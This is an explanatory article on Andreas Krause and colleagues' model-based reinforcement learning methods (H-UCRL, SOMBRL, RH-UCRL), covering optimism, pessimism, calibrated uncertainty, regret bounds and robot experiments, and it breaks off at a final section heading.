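# Andreas Krause on optimism, pessimism and robustness in model-based reinforcement learning

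## How a learning agent represents what it does not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of how a system responds to actions, then uses the model to choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A model learned from few trials will be wrong in places, but the agent still has to choose a policy, and it can do so by assuming the best outcome that its data leave open, the average or the worst.

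Andreas Krause is a computer science researcher and professor at ETH Zurich, where he leads the Learning & Adaptive Systems Group, according to INSAIT's *Prof. Andreas Krause*. He has worked on versions of this question since his doctoral thesis, which was about optimal information gathering, according to the ETH Board's *Mastermind of active machine learning*. His main co-authors on the subject are Sebastian Curi, Felix Berkenkamp and Ilija Bogunovic. Curi was at ETH and Berkenkamp at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence when they and Krause published their algorithm for optimistic exploration in 2020. Bogunovic worked with Curi and Krause on planning against a worst-case opponent.

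Krause's most general statement on uncertainty is in *Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook that grew out of an ETH course. Krause and Hübotter (2025) hold that intelligence requires more than prediction, and that a system should also estimate how uncertain its predictions are and use that uncertainty when making decisions.

### The learning loop

The system has a state s, for instance the angle and speed of each joint in a robot arm, and the agent picks an action a, for instance the torque at each motor. The next state is

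s' = f(s, a) + ω

where f is the dynamics and ω is random noise. The agent does not know f. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, describe learning as a loop:

1. Choose a policy π on the strength of the current model.
2. Reset the system to its starting state and run π for one episode of H steps.
3. Add the H observed transitions to the data and update the model.

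The loop runs for T episodes. J(f, π) is the total reward that policy π collects in one episode under dynamics f, averaged over the noise. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest J under the true f, but it can compute J only for dynamics it has modelled.

The set-up assumes a limit on how fast f changes with its inputs, so similar states and actions lead to similar next states. It also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, though this is easy to relax, and that someone can reset the system after each episode. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but a physical machine may be damaged before the episode ends. Krause and Hübotter remark that in practice people almost always pair reinforcement learning with a simulator.

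The loop is harder than ordinary curve-fitting because the policy determines what data the agent collects. If the agent never swings its arm to the left, it gets no data about movements in that direction, and its model of them doesn't improve.

### Noise and ignorance

*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of an autonomous car whose designers know only that its mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. A net force of 5,000 newtons will accelerate it at somewhere between 4.76 and 5.26 metres per second squared. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data, and a few test drives would narrow the range. Gusts of wind add aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself. They push the car differently on every drive, and the agent cannot predict the next gust however many past drives it has data from.

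The textbook separates the two with a standard identity of probability theory. If f̃ stands for one possible version of the dynamics, then

Var[s'] = E[Var(s' | f̃)] + Var(E[s' | f̃])

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise within each version, averaged over versions. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the mean differs between versions.

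The distinction matters for planning because the car's unknown mass is the same at every step of a drive, while the wind changes. A simulation that drew a new mass at each step would understate how far the real car might stray from its predicted path, because the effects of heavy and light draws would cancel out. Krause and Hübotter therefore recommend fixing one version of the dynamics for each simulated trajectory, varying only the noise within it, and repeating the simulation with other versions.

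According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, interest in the distinction has grown with practical use and its safety requirements. The distinction is less clear than the car example suggests. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the terms have no precise definition, since what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. An anemometer on the bonnet would turn part of the wind from noise into something the agent could learn. Similarly, according to the textbook, fitting a straight line to a curved process puts the misfit in the noise term, and a richer model would move much of it out again. An agent whose model is too simple can therefore mistake its own ignorance for noise and see no reason to explore.

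### Calibrated models

For planning, the agent needs its epistemic uncertainty as a number at every state and action. The model supplies a best guess μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a). Curi and colleagues call the model calibrated if there is a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

for all states, all actions and all episodes at once, and for each coordinate of the state separately. All dynamics that lie within these bounds are plausible models.

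This requirement is much stronger than calibration in the everyday sense, which the textbook also uses. In that sense, a forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Such a forecaster may be badly wrong in a few places and still be right on average. Those few errors matter to a planner because it searches many policies for the highest predicted return, and so tends to choose policies whose return the model overestimates. Krause and Hübotter call this the key pitfall of planning with a single best-guess model, even a very accurate one, and add that the errors compound over the steps of an episode.

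One source of μ and σ is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its user chooses a kernel k, a formula for how strongly the values of f at two inputs go together. Given observed outputs y at past inputs, and noise of variance λ, the prediction at a new input x is

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of past inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each past input, and I is the identity matrix. When x is near the past inputs, σ is small, and it returns to its starting value as x moves far away from them.

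Gaussian processes are provably calibrated if f is smooth enough in the sense of the kernel, which means that a certain norm ‖f‖ is finite. The textbook gives a β that suffices, but it depends on ‖f‖, which an experimenter has to guess because f is unknown. The formula for σ does not contain the observed values y. With a fixed kernel, the width of the error bounds therefore depends on where the agent has looked and not on how surprising the results were, so a badly chosen kernel can leave the agent confident and wrong.

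Neural networks handle large data sets and many dimensions better. The usual way to get μ and σ from them is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then use the average of their predictions as μ and the spread as σ. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network also outputs a noise variance, which covers the aleatoric part. The spread is a reasonable measure of ignorance as long as the predictions differ where data are missing, but training does not guarantee this, and σ is too small when the predictions happen to agree there.

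Curi and colleagues say that ensembles are not calibrated in general, but that one can recalibrate them to meet the condition above. That is a generous view of recalibration. The methods in the textbook compare a model's stated confidence with observed frequency on data held out from training, and adjust the confidence to match. This makes the model calibrated on average for inputs like the held-out ones, but the condition covers every state and action, including those the agent has never visited, which are the ones that matter for exploration. Krause and Hübotter write that efficient and reliable uncertainty estimation for large models "remains an important open challenge".

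### Regret, and the case for optimism

To compare ways of acting under uncertainty one needs a score. The usual one is regret, the total return lost over all episodes compared with always using the best policy π⋆:

R_T = Σ [J(f, π⋆) − J(f, π_t)], summed over episodes t = 1, …, T

Regret is sublinear if the average loss per episode, R_T / T, goes to zero as T grows. If regret grows like √T, for example, quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the total loss and halves the average loss. An agent that keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate never achieves sublinear regret, because those actions keep adding to its loss. An agent that never explores may also fail to achieve it, if it settles on a mediocre policy.

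Regret adds up shortfalls in expected return across episodes, so a disastrous early episode counts only as one large term, and its effect on the average shrinks as more episodes follow.

Krause's route to sublinear regret goes back to a simpler problem without states, where the agent picks a point x, observes f(x) plus noise, and wants to find the maximum of f in few tries. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, a paper that Krause co-wrote and that appeared at a conference in 2010, use the example of finding the hottest spot in a building when each sensor reading drains a battery. Always reading the sensor with the largest σ wastes effort on places that are plainly cold. Always reading the one with the largest μ is, in their words, "too greedy too soon" and gets stuck on a local peak. Their rule, GP-UCB (for Gaussian process upper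 confidence bound), picks the point with the largest

μ(x) + β σ(x)

which is the highest value that f could plausibly take there. (The paper writes √β for β.)

Suppose the model is calibrated, x⋆ is the true maximum and x is the point that the rule picks. Then f(x⋆) is at most μ(x⋆) + βσ(x⋆), which is at most μ(x) + βσ(x) because the rule picked x. Since f(x) is at least μ(x) − βσ(x), the loss f(x⋆) − f(x) is at most 2βσ(x). An optimistic agent can therefore lose much only at a point where it was very uncertain, and trying that point reduces the uncertainty. A pessimistic agent may instead avoid a good option and never find out that it was good.

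Adding up the losses gives a regret of order β√(γ_T T), where γ_T, the maximum information gain, measures how much can be learned about f from T observations. These were the first sublinear regret bounds for this setting. For the common Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to very smooth functions, γ_T grows like (log T)^(d+1) in d dimensions, slowly in T but steeply in d. If the values of f at different points are unrelated, γ_T grows in proportion to T and the bound is no longer sublinear. In Krause's later bounds for reinforcement learning, a related quantity, the model complexity Γ_T, takes the place of γ_T.

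### From points to policies

With policies instead of points, the agent has several ways to use its plausible models. Greedy planning chooses the policy with the best expected return, averaged over the model's uncertainty:

π = argmax_π E[J(f̃, π)], with f̃ distributed according to the data

Two well-known algorithms, PILCO (2011) and PETS (2018), work this way and learn from remarkably few trials. Thompson sampling draws a single f̃ at random from the models that the data support, each with its own probability, and plans as if it were the truth:

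π = argmax_π J(f̃, π), for the one f̃ drawn in this episode

Upper-confidence planning carries the GP-UCB idea over. With M for the set of plausible models, it maximises jointly over policies and models:

π = argmax_π max_{f̃ ∈ M} J(f̃, π)

An invented example shows how greedy planning, upper-confidence planning and Thompson sampling differ. Suppose there are five plausible models, all equally probable. Policy A returns 5 under each of them. Policy B returns 20 under one and 0 under the other four, and a single episode of B reveals whether the favourable model is true. B averages 4, so a greedy agent picks A, learns nothing about B, and picks A in every later episode. If the favourable model is true, the agent loses 15 per episode. That model has a one-in-five chance of being true, so the expected regret over T episodes is 3T. An upper-confidence agent tries B first and drops it if it fails,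 for an expected regret of 4 however large T is. A Thompson sampling agent may take several episodes to try B, and its expected regret levels off at about 16. Greedy planning has the lowest expected regret only when there is one episode.

If B returns −500 instead of 0 when it fails, upper-confidence planning still tries B first, because it uses only the best case, and its expected regret rises to 404. Greedy planning then takes 135 episodes to lose more than that, assuming a failure doesn't break the machine.

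For tasks with safety limits, Krause and Hübotter's textbook advice is to be optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about safety violations. The agent chooses the policy with the highest return under its most favourable plausible model, but only from policies whose expected safety cost stays below a set limit under the least favourable one. They treat the two differently because the agent can learn from a disappointing reward, while a violation can cause harm.

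Curi and colleagues note that greedy planning is provably good only in special cases, such as linear dynamics with quadratic costs, and that elsewhere its exploration comes from little more than noise. It still dominated in practice because the alternatives were hard to compute. Thompson sampling needs a complete function drawn from the model, which is intractable for a Gaussian process over a continuous domain. Jaksch and colleagues had made upper-confidence planning work in 2010 for systems with a small number of states and actions, but on a continuous system the planner must search over functions as well as policies. It has to choose a value within the error bounds at every state and action, and the best choice at one state depends on the policy and on the choices at all the states that follow. Standard planners take one model as given and search only over policies, so they do not in general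 solve this joint problem. Chowdhury and Gopalan proposed an upper-confidence algorithm for continuous systems in 2019 but acknowledged that it was intractable to implement. A year later, Curi and colleagues introduced hallucinated control, an imaginary extra input that lets the planner pick an outcome within the model's error bounds, which turns the search over models into a search over actions.

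## Exploring by optimism: H-UCRL and its successor SOMBRL

### Hallucinated control

Curi and colleagues named their algorithm H-UCRL, for hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning. It starts from a change of notation. One can write any dynamics f̃ that stays within the model's error bounds as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a)

where η supplies a number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the state. At η = 0 the next state is the model's best guess, and at η = 1 or −1 it sits at the edge of the error bounds. Choosing a plausible model is therefore the same as choosing η. Since the policy π already fixes the action at every state, η only has to depend on the state, and so it is simply a second policy. The planner can treat it as an extra set of motors that cost nothing to run and can push the next state as far as the model's ignorance allows. H-UCRL picks the π and η that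 together give the highest J(f̃, π).

An ordinary greedy planner can solve this enlarged problem, because it again consists of one known system and a set of controls. However, the action space grows from q real controls to q + p controls, where p is the number of state coordinates. For a pendulum, this means 3 controls instead of 1.

In each episode, H-UCRL does the following:

1. It trains one neural network for π and one for η on trajectories simulated with the current model, along with a third network, the critic, that estimates the reward still to come.
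2. At every step of the real episode it refines both actions by planning a short way ahead from the state that the system has actually reached. The critic stands in for everything beyond that.
3. It executes only the real action and records what happens.
4. It updates μ and σ with the new data.

Replanning at every step corrects for errors in the model, but Curi and colleagues acknowledge that it is too slow for real-time use. They ran all their experiments in simulation.

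An invented one-step example shows how optimism differs from greedy planning. Standing still earns 0. Acting carries a penalty of 0.1 and earns a reward of 1 if the next state is at least 0.7. The model predicts that acting leads to a next state with mean μ = 0.2 and standard deviation σ = 0.3, and β = 2. The example ignores noise, and its reward jumps from 0 to 1, which breaks the theory's assumption that rewards change smoothly. A greedy planner that treats the next state as normally distributed calculates a probability of about 5% for the reward. The expected return from acting is then 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the planner stays still, collects no data about acting, and makes the same choice in every later episode.

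H-UCRL can place the next state anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. It sets η = 1 to reach 0.8, which gives acting a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent acts. If the real next state turns out to be close to 0.2, σ shrinks. Once σ is down to 0.05, the highest state within reach is 0.3, acting has a value of −0.1, and the agent stops. It loses 0.1 on each failed attempt. If acting had led to the reward, the agent would have gained 0.9 in every episode from then on.

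Over many steps, hallucinated control becomes more optimistic than this, because the planner chooses η separately at each state. H-UCRL therefore departs from Krause and Hübotter's advice to keep one version of the dynamics for a whole simulated trajectory. In its plans, the car of unknown mass can be light whenever it accelerates and heavy whenever it coasts into the wind, even though a real car's mass stays the same. The advantage is that the model needs calibrated error bounds only for one step ahead, not for whole trajectories.

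Later comparisons do not always use the original H-UCRL. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) uses a version that draws several random values of η at each simulated step and keeps the next state with the highest immediate reward. This optimism is weaker when rewards are rare, because all the candidate states tie until a reward is one step away.

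### The regret bound

If the model is calibrated, the regret of H-UCRL is, with high probability, at most

R_T ≤ O(L_σ^H β^H √(T H³ Γ_T))

where L_σ is a limit on how fast σ changes from one input to the next. The model complexity Γ_T is

Γ_T = max Σ_t Σ_{(s,a) ∈ D_t} ‖σ_{t−1}(s, a)‖²

with the maximum taken over all data sets D_1, …, D_T of H points each. It is the total squared uncertainty that an agent would meet in T episodes if it always went where it knew least. In general nobody can compute it, but its growth is what counts. Like the maximum information gain in the GP-UCB bound, it grows slowly if each observation also tells the model about many other states, and in proportion to T if the model does not generalise at all.

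By the same argument as for GP-UCB, the loss in an episode is at most the difference between the predicted and actual return of the policy that H-UCRL ran. To bound this difference, Curi and colleagues compare the imagined and real trajectories step by step. Both start in the same state, and after one step they are at most 2βσ apart. The gap can then multiply at every step, because the imagined trajectory passes through slightly different states, where σ may be larger and the planner can choose a different η. Over H steps this produces the factor L_σ^H β^H.

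For Gaussian processes with the Gaussian kernel, β and Γ_T grow only like powers of log T, so the bound is sublinear. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, β grows like a power of T. The bound raises β to the power H, so it is not sublinear when episodes are long.

The bound also grows exponentially with H, which makes it too large to be informative. With β = 2 and L_σ = 1, the factor is about 1,000 for episodes of 10 steps. It is about 10^120 for the 400-step episodes of the pendulum experiment, and no experiment could run long enough for the bound to give a useful limit on average loss. Curi and colleagues describe the factor as a trade-off for having a practical algorithm. β^H would disappear if the planner considered only models as smooth as the true system, but the search would again be intractable, as in Chowdhury and Gopalan's algorithm. The agent would also need to know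 in advance how smooth the system is. The bound also assumes that the planner finds the best combination of π and η, which a planner built on neural networks may not do.

### When optimism helped

The practical evidence for H-UCRL comes from simulated control tasks. Curi and colleagues rewarded good states, subtracted an action penalty weighted by ρ, and compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and Thompson sampling at several values of ρ. They used an ensemble of five probabilistic networks as the model, except in some of the pendulum runs.

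In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and earns a reward only near the top. Doing nothing earns zero, and with a penalty ρ on actions, small movements earn less than zero, so an agent that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck doing nothing. Without the penalty, all three methods solved the task, because random variation in the actions was enough to find the swing. At ρ = 0.1 greedy planning succeeded only some of the time, and at ρ = 0.2 only H-UCRL swung the pendulum up. The result was the same with Gaussian processes and with two kinds of ensemble. H-UCRL's simulated trajectories already reached the top in the first episode, and the real ones came to match them as the model improved. On a cart-pole, where the agent swings up a pole by moving the cart beneath it, H-UCRL found the manoeuvre by the fifth episode at a penalty of 0.2, while Thompson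 sampling found it in only one run, after the thirty-fifth episode.

Optimism made no difference when a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target (Reacher) or push an object to one (Pusher). All three methods did equally well over 50 episodes at every penalty. The reward in these tasks rises steadily as the arm or the object approaches the goal, so it guides even a greedy agent in the right direction. To test this explanation, Curi and colleagues repeated Reacher with a reward that the arm earns only close to the target. H-UCRL then did better than the other two methods, especially at larger penalties.

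It also learned faster on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state coordinates and six motors, even without a penalty on actions. This suggests optimism can help when the movement is hard to discover, not only when actions are penalized. These comparisons used five random seeds per method, which is enough to show the total failures on the pendulum but leaves smaller differences uncertain.

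Thompson sampling has good theoretical guarantees, so its failures surprised Curi and colleagues, who tested several explanations. Its networks' predictions for the next step varied at least as much as those in the H-UCRL runs, so the networks had not become too similar. Larger ensembles hardly helped. At ρ = 0.1, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each found the swing in one run out of five, and at ρ = 0.2 no ensemble found it. Two other ways of drawing approximate models also failed whenever there was a penalty.

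The most informative test used models saved during H-UCRL's own training. After the first episode, H-UCRL could always plan an imagined swing-up with the five networks together, but no single network allowed one. Thompson sampling draws one network and plans the whole episode with it, so that network has to be favourable at every step. H-UCRL only needs error bounds that are wide enough at each step, because it always plans with the favourable end of those bounds. Curi and colleagues estimate that if B networks give enough variety for one step, H steps require B^H networks. With five networks and only ten steps, that is almost ten million. The experiments are therefore evidence against Thompson sampling with the approximate models then available. They did not test it with exact draws, which are intractable for these systems.

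### SOMBRL: a bonus for uncertainty

The extra controls become a burden when a system has many state coordinates. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, a paper from November 2025 that Krause co-wrote, give the example of a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state coordinates, for which H-UCRL would have to plan with 88 controls. They propose to do without hallucinated control. Their algorithm, SOMBRL (for scalable and optimistic model-based reinforcement learning), plans with the best-guess model alone and adds a bonus to the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

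π = argmax_π E[Σ r(s, a) + λ ‖σ(s, a)‖], with s' = μ(s, a) + ω

At λ = 0 this is planning with the best guess. When λ is very large, the agent ignores the task and only explores.

In the example above, the best guess for acting is 0.2, which earns no reward. With λ = 1, acting carries a penalty of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.3, so it is worth 0.2 and the agent acts. Standing still has a known outcome and brings no bonus. Once σ has fallen to 0.05, acting is worth −0.05 and the agent stops. These decisions are the same as H-UCRL's, but they depend on λ, and below λ = 1/3 the agent would never have acted. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the uncertainty could lead to a reward. If the reward required a next state of 2, which is out of reach, the agent would stay still under H-UCRL but would still try acting under SOMBRL with λ = 1.

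SOMBRL still counts as optimistic because of a result about prediction errors. For a large enough λ, the difference between a policy's true return and its return under the best-guess model is at most λ times the uncertainty that the policy is expected to meet along the way. Adding that amount to the predicted return therefore gives a figure at least as high as the true one, for every policy at once. From this Sukhija and colleagues derive the bound

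R_T ≤ O(Γ_T^{3/2} √T)

where Γ_T now stands for the maximum information gain, which limits the H-UCRL version of Γ_T when the model is a Gaussian process. The bound hides a factor of H³, which is far milder than β^H. It assumes Gaussian noise. For the wider class of noise that H-UCRL allows, SOMBRL has to plan with a smoothed version of μ, and its constants still grow exponentially with H, though β^H is gone. The bound is sublinear for the Gaussian kernel. For a Matérn kernel, the growth rates in the paper make it sublinear only if the kernel's smoothness parameter exceeds the number of states and controls combined, a demanding condition for a robot.

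In 2020, Kakade and colleagues proved a bound that is better by a factor of √Γ_T, but they assumed that the joint search over policies and models could be solved. Sukhija and colleagues also prove a bound for learning without resets, which matters for physical machines. For this bound, they assume that no policy available to the agent lets the system run out of control.

The λ in these proofs is much larger than anything used in practice. It equals C · H · (1 + √p) · β divided by the standard deviation of the noise, where C is the larger of the maximum reward and the maximum uncertainty. For a system the size of Half-Cheetah with 1,000-step episodes, C = 1, β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, λ is about 100,000. Sukhija and colleagues set λ to 10 in their experiments with Gaussian processes, and for most of the larger tasks they used a rule that raises λ when the policy explores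 less than a slowly updated copy of itself. Their experiments are therefore evidence that a bonus for uncertainty works, but they do not test the guarantee.

### From simulated pendulums to a real car

With Gaussian process models, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL on two small tasks, a pendulum and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. H-UCRL did better than the greedy methods. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that H-UCRL's enlarged planning problem is hard to solve well even on tasks this small. Training on the pendulum took 90 minutes with H-UCRL and 30 with SOMBRL, and training on the car task took about 32 minutes and 14 minutes respectively. On larger tasks where the agent observes the state directly, including the humanoid, they added SOMBRL's bonus to the existing algorithm MBPO. This version did better than the greedy versions on every task, including two with rare rewards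 where the greedy versions failed completely.

Learning from images is harder because the agent has to build its own description of the state from pixels. Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to Dreamer, a widely used algorithm that learns a model from images and trains its policy inside it. The bonus made no difference on most image tasks. It helped on Finger Spin, where a simulated finger has to spin an object, and on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer never scored. When they added a penalty for large actions to Finger Spin and a cart-pole task, plain Dreamer failed on both, but the optimistic version did not. This repeats the 2020 finding on a far larger system.

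On two other tasks, Reacher Hard and Finger Turn Hard, plain Dreamer learned from fewer trials than SOMBRL, so Sukhija and colleagues' conclusion that SOMBRL performs best "in all cases" is too strong. They think that λ was too high for these tasks. The bonus seems most useful when rewards are rare or actions are penalized, but an experimenter may not know beforehand whether a task is like this.

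In the last experiment, a real radio-controlled car had to drift into a parking position. With the bonus, it learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. The greedy baseline, which used the same kind of model, succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay still. Sukhija and colleagues had deliberately made the reward sparse. The two methods did about equally well in simulation with the original reward, which also guides the car from further away, so an engineer who knows enough to write a more helpful reward may not need optimism. The bonus's weight λ fell steadily from 0.5 to zero by the tenth episode, so the car planned greedily for the second half of its training.

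SOMBRL still needs a model that provides uncertainty estimates, which usually means training an ensemble. The extra computing time was about 10% with Dreamer and about 40% with MBPO.

### Work since SOMBRL

Both algorithms assume that the system stays the same while the agent learns. If the car's tyres wear down, old data become outdated, but σ stays small where the agent has already driven, so neither algorithm encourages it to explore there again. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) notes that SOMBRL's analysis depends on this assumption and extends the problem to systems that change over time.

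Another assumption is that the agent knows the reward function. *UBP2* (2026) drops this assumption for preference-based learning, where the agent infers the reward from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The method adds separate bonuses for uncertainty about the dynamics, the reward and the long-run value of a state. Its regret bound for Gaussian processes is sublinear only if a further error term grows sublinearly.

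*Optimistic World Models* (2026) moves the optimism into the model's training, with an extra term that steers the model towards dynamics with higher rewards. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited training data, this raised Dreamer's average score from 97% to 153% of a human player's. A few games with very high scores can raise such an average a lot, but the gain is much larger than what Sukhija and colleagues found on most of their image tasks.

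## Planning against a worst-case opponent: RH-UCRL

H-UCRL and SOMBRL learn a policy for the system that the agent trains on, but the system may behave differently once the policy is in use. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) give the example of an autonomous car that learns to brake. The road surface, tyre pressure, load and brake wear will all vary later, and nobody can simulate every combination during training. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL (robust H-UCRL), trains the agent against an adversary that controls these conditions, to find a policy that brakes reliably even under the worst conditions in a given range.

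### The adversary

The dynamics now have a third input:

s' = f(s, a, ā) + ω

where ā is the adversary's action, for instance the friction of the road at that moment. The adversary has its own policy π̄, sees the same state as the agent, and tries to make the return as low as possible. With J(f, π, π̄) for the expected return when both policies run, the best robust policy is

π⋆ = argmax_π min_π̄ J(f, π, π̄)

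The adversary chooses after the agent, so each policy faces the opponent that is worst for that policy. If a braking policy copes with ice but fails under a heavy load, its score is its performance under the heavy load. The adversary can represent something that isn't hostile, such as an unknown load. Curi (2021) explains in *How to explore to find a robust control policy?* that a policy that performs well under the worst load the adversary can select should also perform well under any other load.

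With more data, the agent can learn how a heavy load affects braking, but it cannot prevent someone from loading the car. It therefore has to explore to learn the effects of such disturbances, and then needs a policy that withstands them.

### Optimism for the agent, pessimism for the adversary

For a given pair of policies, RH-UCRL estimates the highest return that any plausible model allows, J^o(π, π̄), and the lowest, J^p(π, π̄). It finds both with hallucinated control, which pushes the next state towards high returns for J^o and towards low returns for J^p. The algorithm then works as follows:

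1. The agent picks the policy with the best optimistic worst case, π_t = argmax_π min_π̄ J^o(π, π̄).
2. The adversary picks the reply with the lowest pessimistic return, π̄_t = argmin_π̄ J^p(π_t, π̄). Both policies run on the system for one episode, and the new data go into the model.
3. After T episodes, the algorithm outputs the agent policy that had the highest pessimistic value, J^p(π_t, π̄_t), when it was picked.

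If the adversary has only one policy to choose from, RH-UCRL is the same as H-UCRL.

This invented example has two agent policies and two adversaries. Each cell gives the pessimistic and optimistic returns before the first episode.

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | [4, 6] | [3, 5] |
| Policy B | [2, 9] | [1, 7] |

The optimistic worst case is 5 for A and 7 for B, so the agent picks B. B's pessimistic return is 2 against adversary 1 and 1 against adversary 2, so the adversary picks adversary 2. Suppose the episode goes badly and B's interval against adversary 2 shrinks to [2, 3]. B's optimistic worst case is now 3, so in the second episode the agent picks A, and the adversary again picks adversary 2. If learning ends there, the algorithm compares the pessimistic values of the two episodes, 1 for B and 3 for A, and outputs A.

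If the model is calibrated, A returns at least 3 against either adversary. B returns at most 3 against adversary 2, so its worst case cannot be better than A's. A purely pessimistic agent would have correctly picked A from the start. But it would have tried only A, so it would have missed B even if B's worst case had been 7.

The adversary is pessimistic for a similar reason. Suppose a third policy has the intervals [3, 4] against adversary 1 and [0, 8] against adversary 2. A greedy adversary that compares the midpoints, 3.5 and 4, picks adversary 1 every time and learns nothing about adversary 2, which might reduce the return to 0. A pessimistic adversary compares the lower bounds, 3 and 0, and tries adversary 2 first.

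Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues had already used this combination for a problem without states in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). They look for a point where an unknown function stays high even if an adversary shifts the point slightly. GP-UCB can settle on a tall, narrow peak, where a small shift sharply lowers the value, while the robust solution is often a lower but broader peak. Their algorithm, StableOpt, picks the point whose upper confidence bound is highest after the worst shift. It then picks the shift with the lowest lower confidence bound, samples the function at the shifted point, and finally reports the point with the best guaranteed value. For the Gaussian kernel, it needs close to the minimum number of samples possible for any algorithm.

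### The guarantee

Curi and colleagues measure robust regret, which compares the worst-case return of each episode's policy with that of the best robust policy:

R_T = Σ [min_π̄ J(f, π⋆, π̄) − min_π̄ J(f, π_t, π̄)], summed over episodes t = 1, …, T

The loss in one episode is at most J^o(π_t, π̄_t) − J^p(π_t, π̄_t). The agent picked the policy with the highest optimistic worst case, so the best robust policy's worst-case value is at most the first term. The adversary picked the reply with the lowest pessimistic value, so π_t's worst-case value is at least the second term. In the first episode of the example, the loss is at most 7 − 1 = 6. As with GP-UCB, a large loss is possible only where the agent is very uncertain.

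Adding up the losses gives, with high probability,

R_T ≤ O(L_r C^H β^H H^{3/2} √(T Γ_T))

where L_r limits how fast the reward changes with its inputs, Γ_T is the model complexity, and

C = (1 + L_f + 2L_σ) √(1 + L_π² + L_π̄²)

combines the corresponding limits for the dynamics, the model's uncertainty and the two players' policies. For Gaussian processes with a linear or a Gaussian kernel, the bound is sublinear. With the Gaussian kernel it contains a power of log T whose exponent is (p + q + q̄)(H + 1)/2, where p, q and q̄ count the state coordinates, the agent's controls and the adversary's controls. Giving the adversary more ways to interfere therefore makes the bound worse, because the agent has more to learn.

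A second result is that, for any margin ε, the algorithm will after enough episodes output a policy whose return against its own worst adversary is within ε of the best that any policy could achieve, again with high probability. Halving ε requires at least four times as many episodes.

As with H-UCRL, the bounds in both results grow exponentially with episode length. If β, ε and all the limits equal 1, C^H is about 255 million for episodes of only 10 steps, and the second result requires about 10²¹ episodes even if Γ_T is no larger than 1.

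### Six simulated robots

Curi and colleagues tested RH-UCRL in the physics simulator MuJoCo on six standard robots: Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Inverted Pendulum, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker. They used an ensemble of five neural networks as the model and ran each experiment five times.

In the most general test, the adversary applied forces to the robot's body, such as the torso of the Walker or the pole of the Inverted Pendulum. RH-UCRL trained for 200 episodes, while the rival robust methods, RARL and RAP, trained for 1,000 because they can learn only from data their current policy has just collected. To measure worst-case return, Curi and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes with SAC, a standard model-free algorithm. This is a harder test than reusing the opponent from training, since the new adversary can learn to exploit weaknesses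 in the finished policy.

RH-UCRL did best overall on worst-case return, although Curi says only that it "usually" had the highest. On the Inverted Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced, it was the only method that found a robust policy. RAP learned to balance the pole against its training adversary, but its policy failed against the new one. No method was best on every robot when the adversary was absent. RARL and RAP did poorly despite having five times as many episodes, which is evidence that RH-UCRL learns from fewer trials but doesn't show which method would be more robust with unlimited data.

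RH-UCRL also matched or beat H-UCRL on most robots when nothing disturbed them, even though H-UCRL had trained under those conditions. Curi and colleagues conclude that an adversary helps exploration. One likely reason is that it pushes the robot into states the agent would not have reached by itself.

To find out whether both players need to explore, they tested two kinds of reduced versions of RH-UCRL. In one, the agent stayed optimistic but the adversary was greedy and used average returns, and in the other, both players were greedy. Both kinds had lower worst-case returns than the full algorithm when the adversary applied forces. The first comparison is good evidence that the adversary's pessimism matters. The evidence for the agent's optimism is less direct, because no version combined a greedy agent with a pessimistic adversary.

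In the second setting, the robot carried out a mixture of the agent's and the adversary's actions, as if its motors were unreliable. RH-UCRL usually had the highest worst-case return, but the reduced versions came closer to it than in the first setting. Curi and colleagues suggest that sharing the controls already produced enough random variation for both players to learn.

In the third, the adversary chose the robot's mass once per episode, from almost zero to twice the normal value for most robots. RH-UCRL's return stayed nearly constant across masses on every robot except the Walker. On the Inverted Pendulum, the greedy adversary showed the weakness described above, settling early on a small mass and never changing it, so the agent learned to handle only that mass. Curi reports that EPOpt did better than RH-UCRL on the Swimmer. EPOpt draws masses at random and trains on the worst fraction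 of episodes, a milder version of the worst case. On the Hopper, model-free learning worked better than model-based learning when both players were greedy. Episodes on this robot can end early, and Curi and colleagues suspect that 200 of them provided too little data for a good model of the kind RH-UCRL also depends on.

### How far the robustness claim goes

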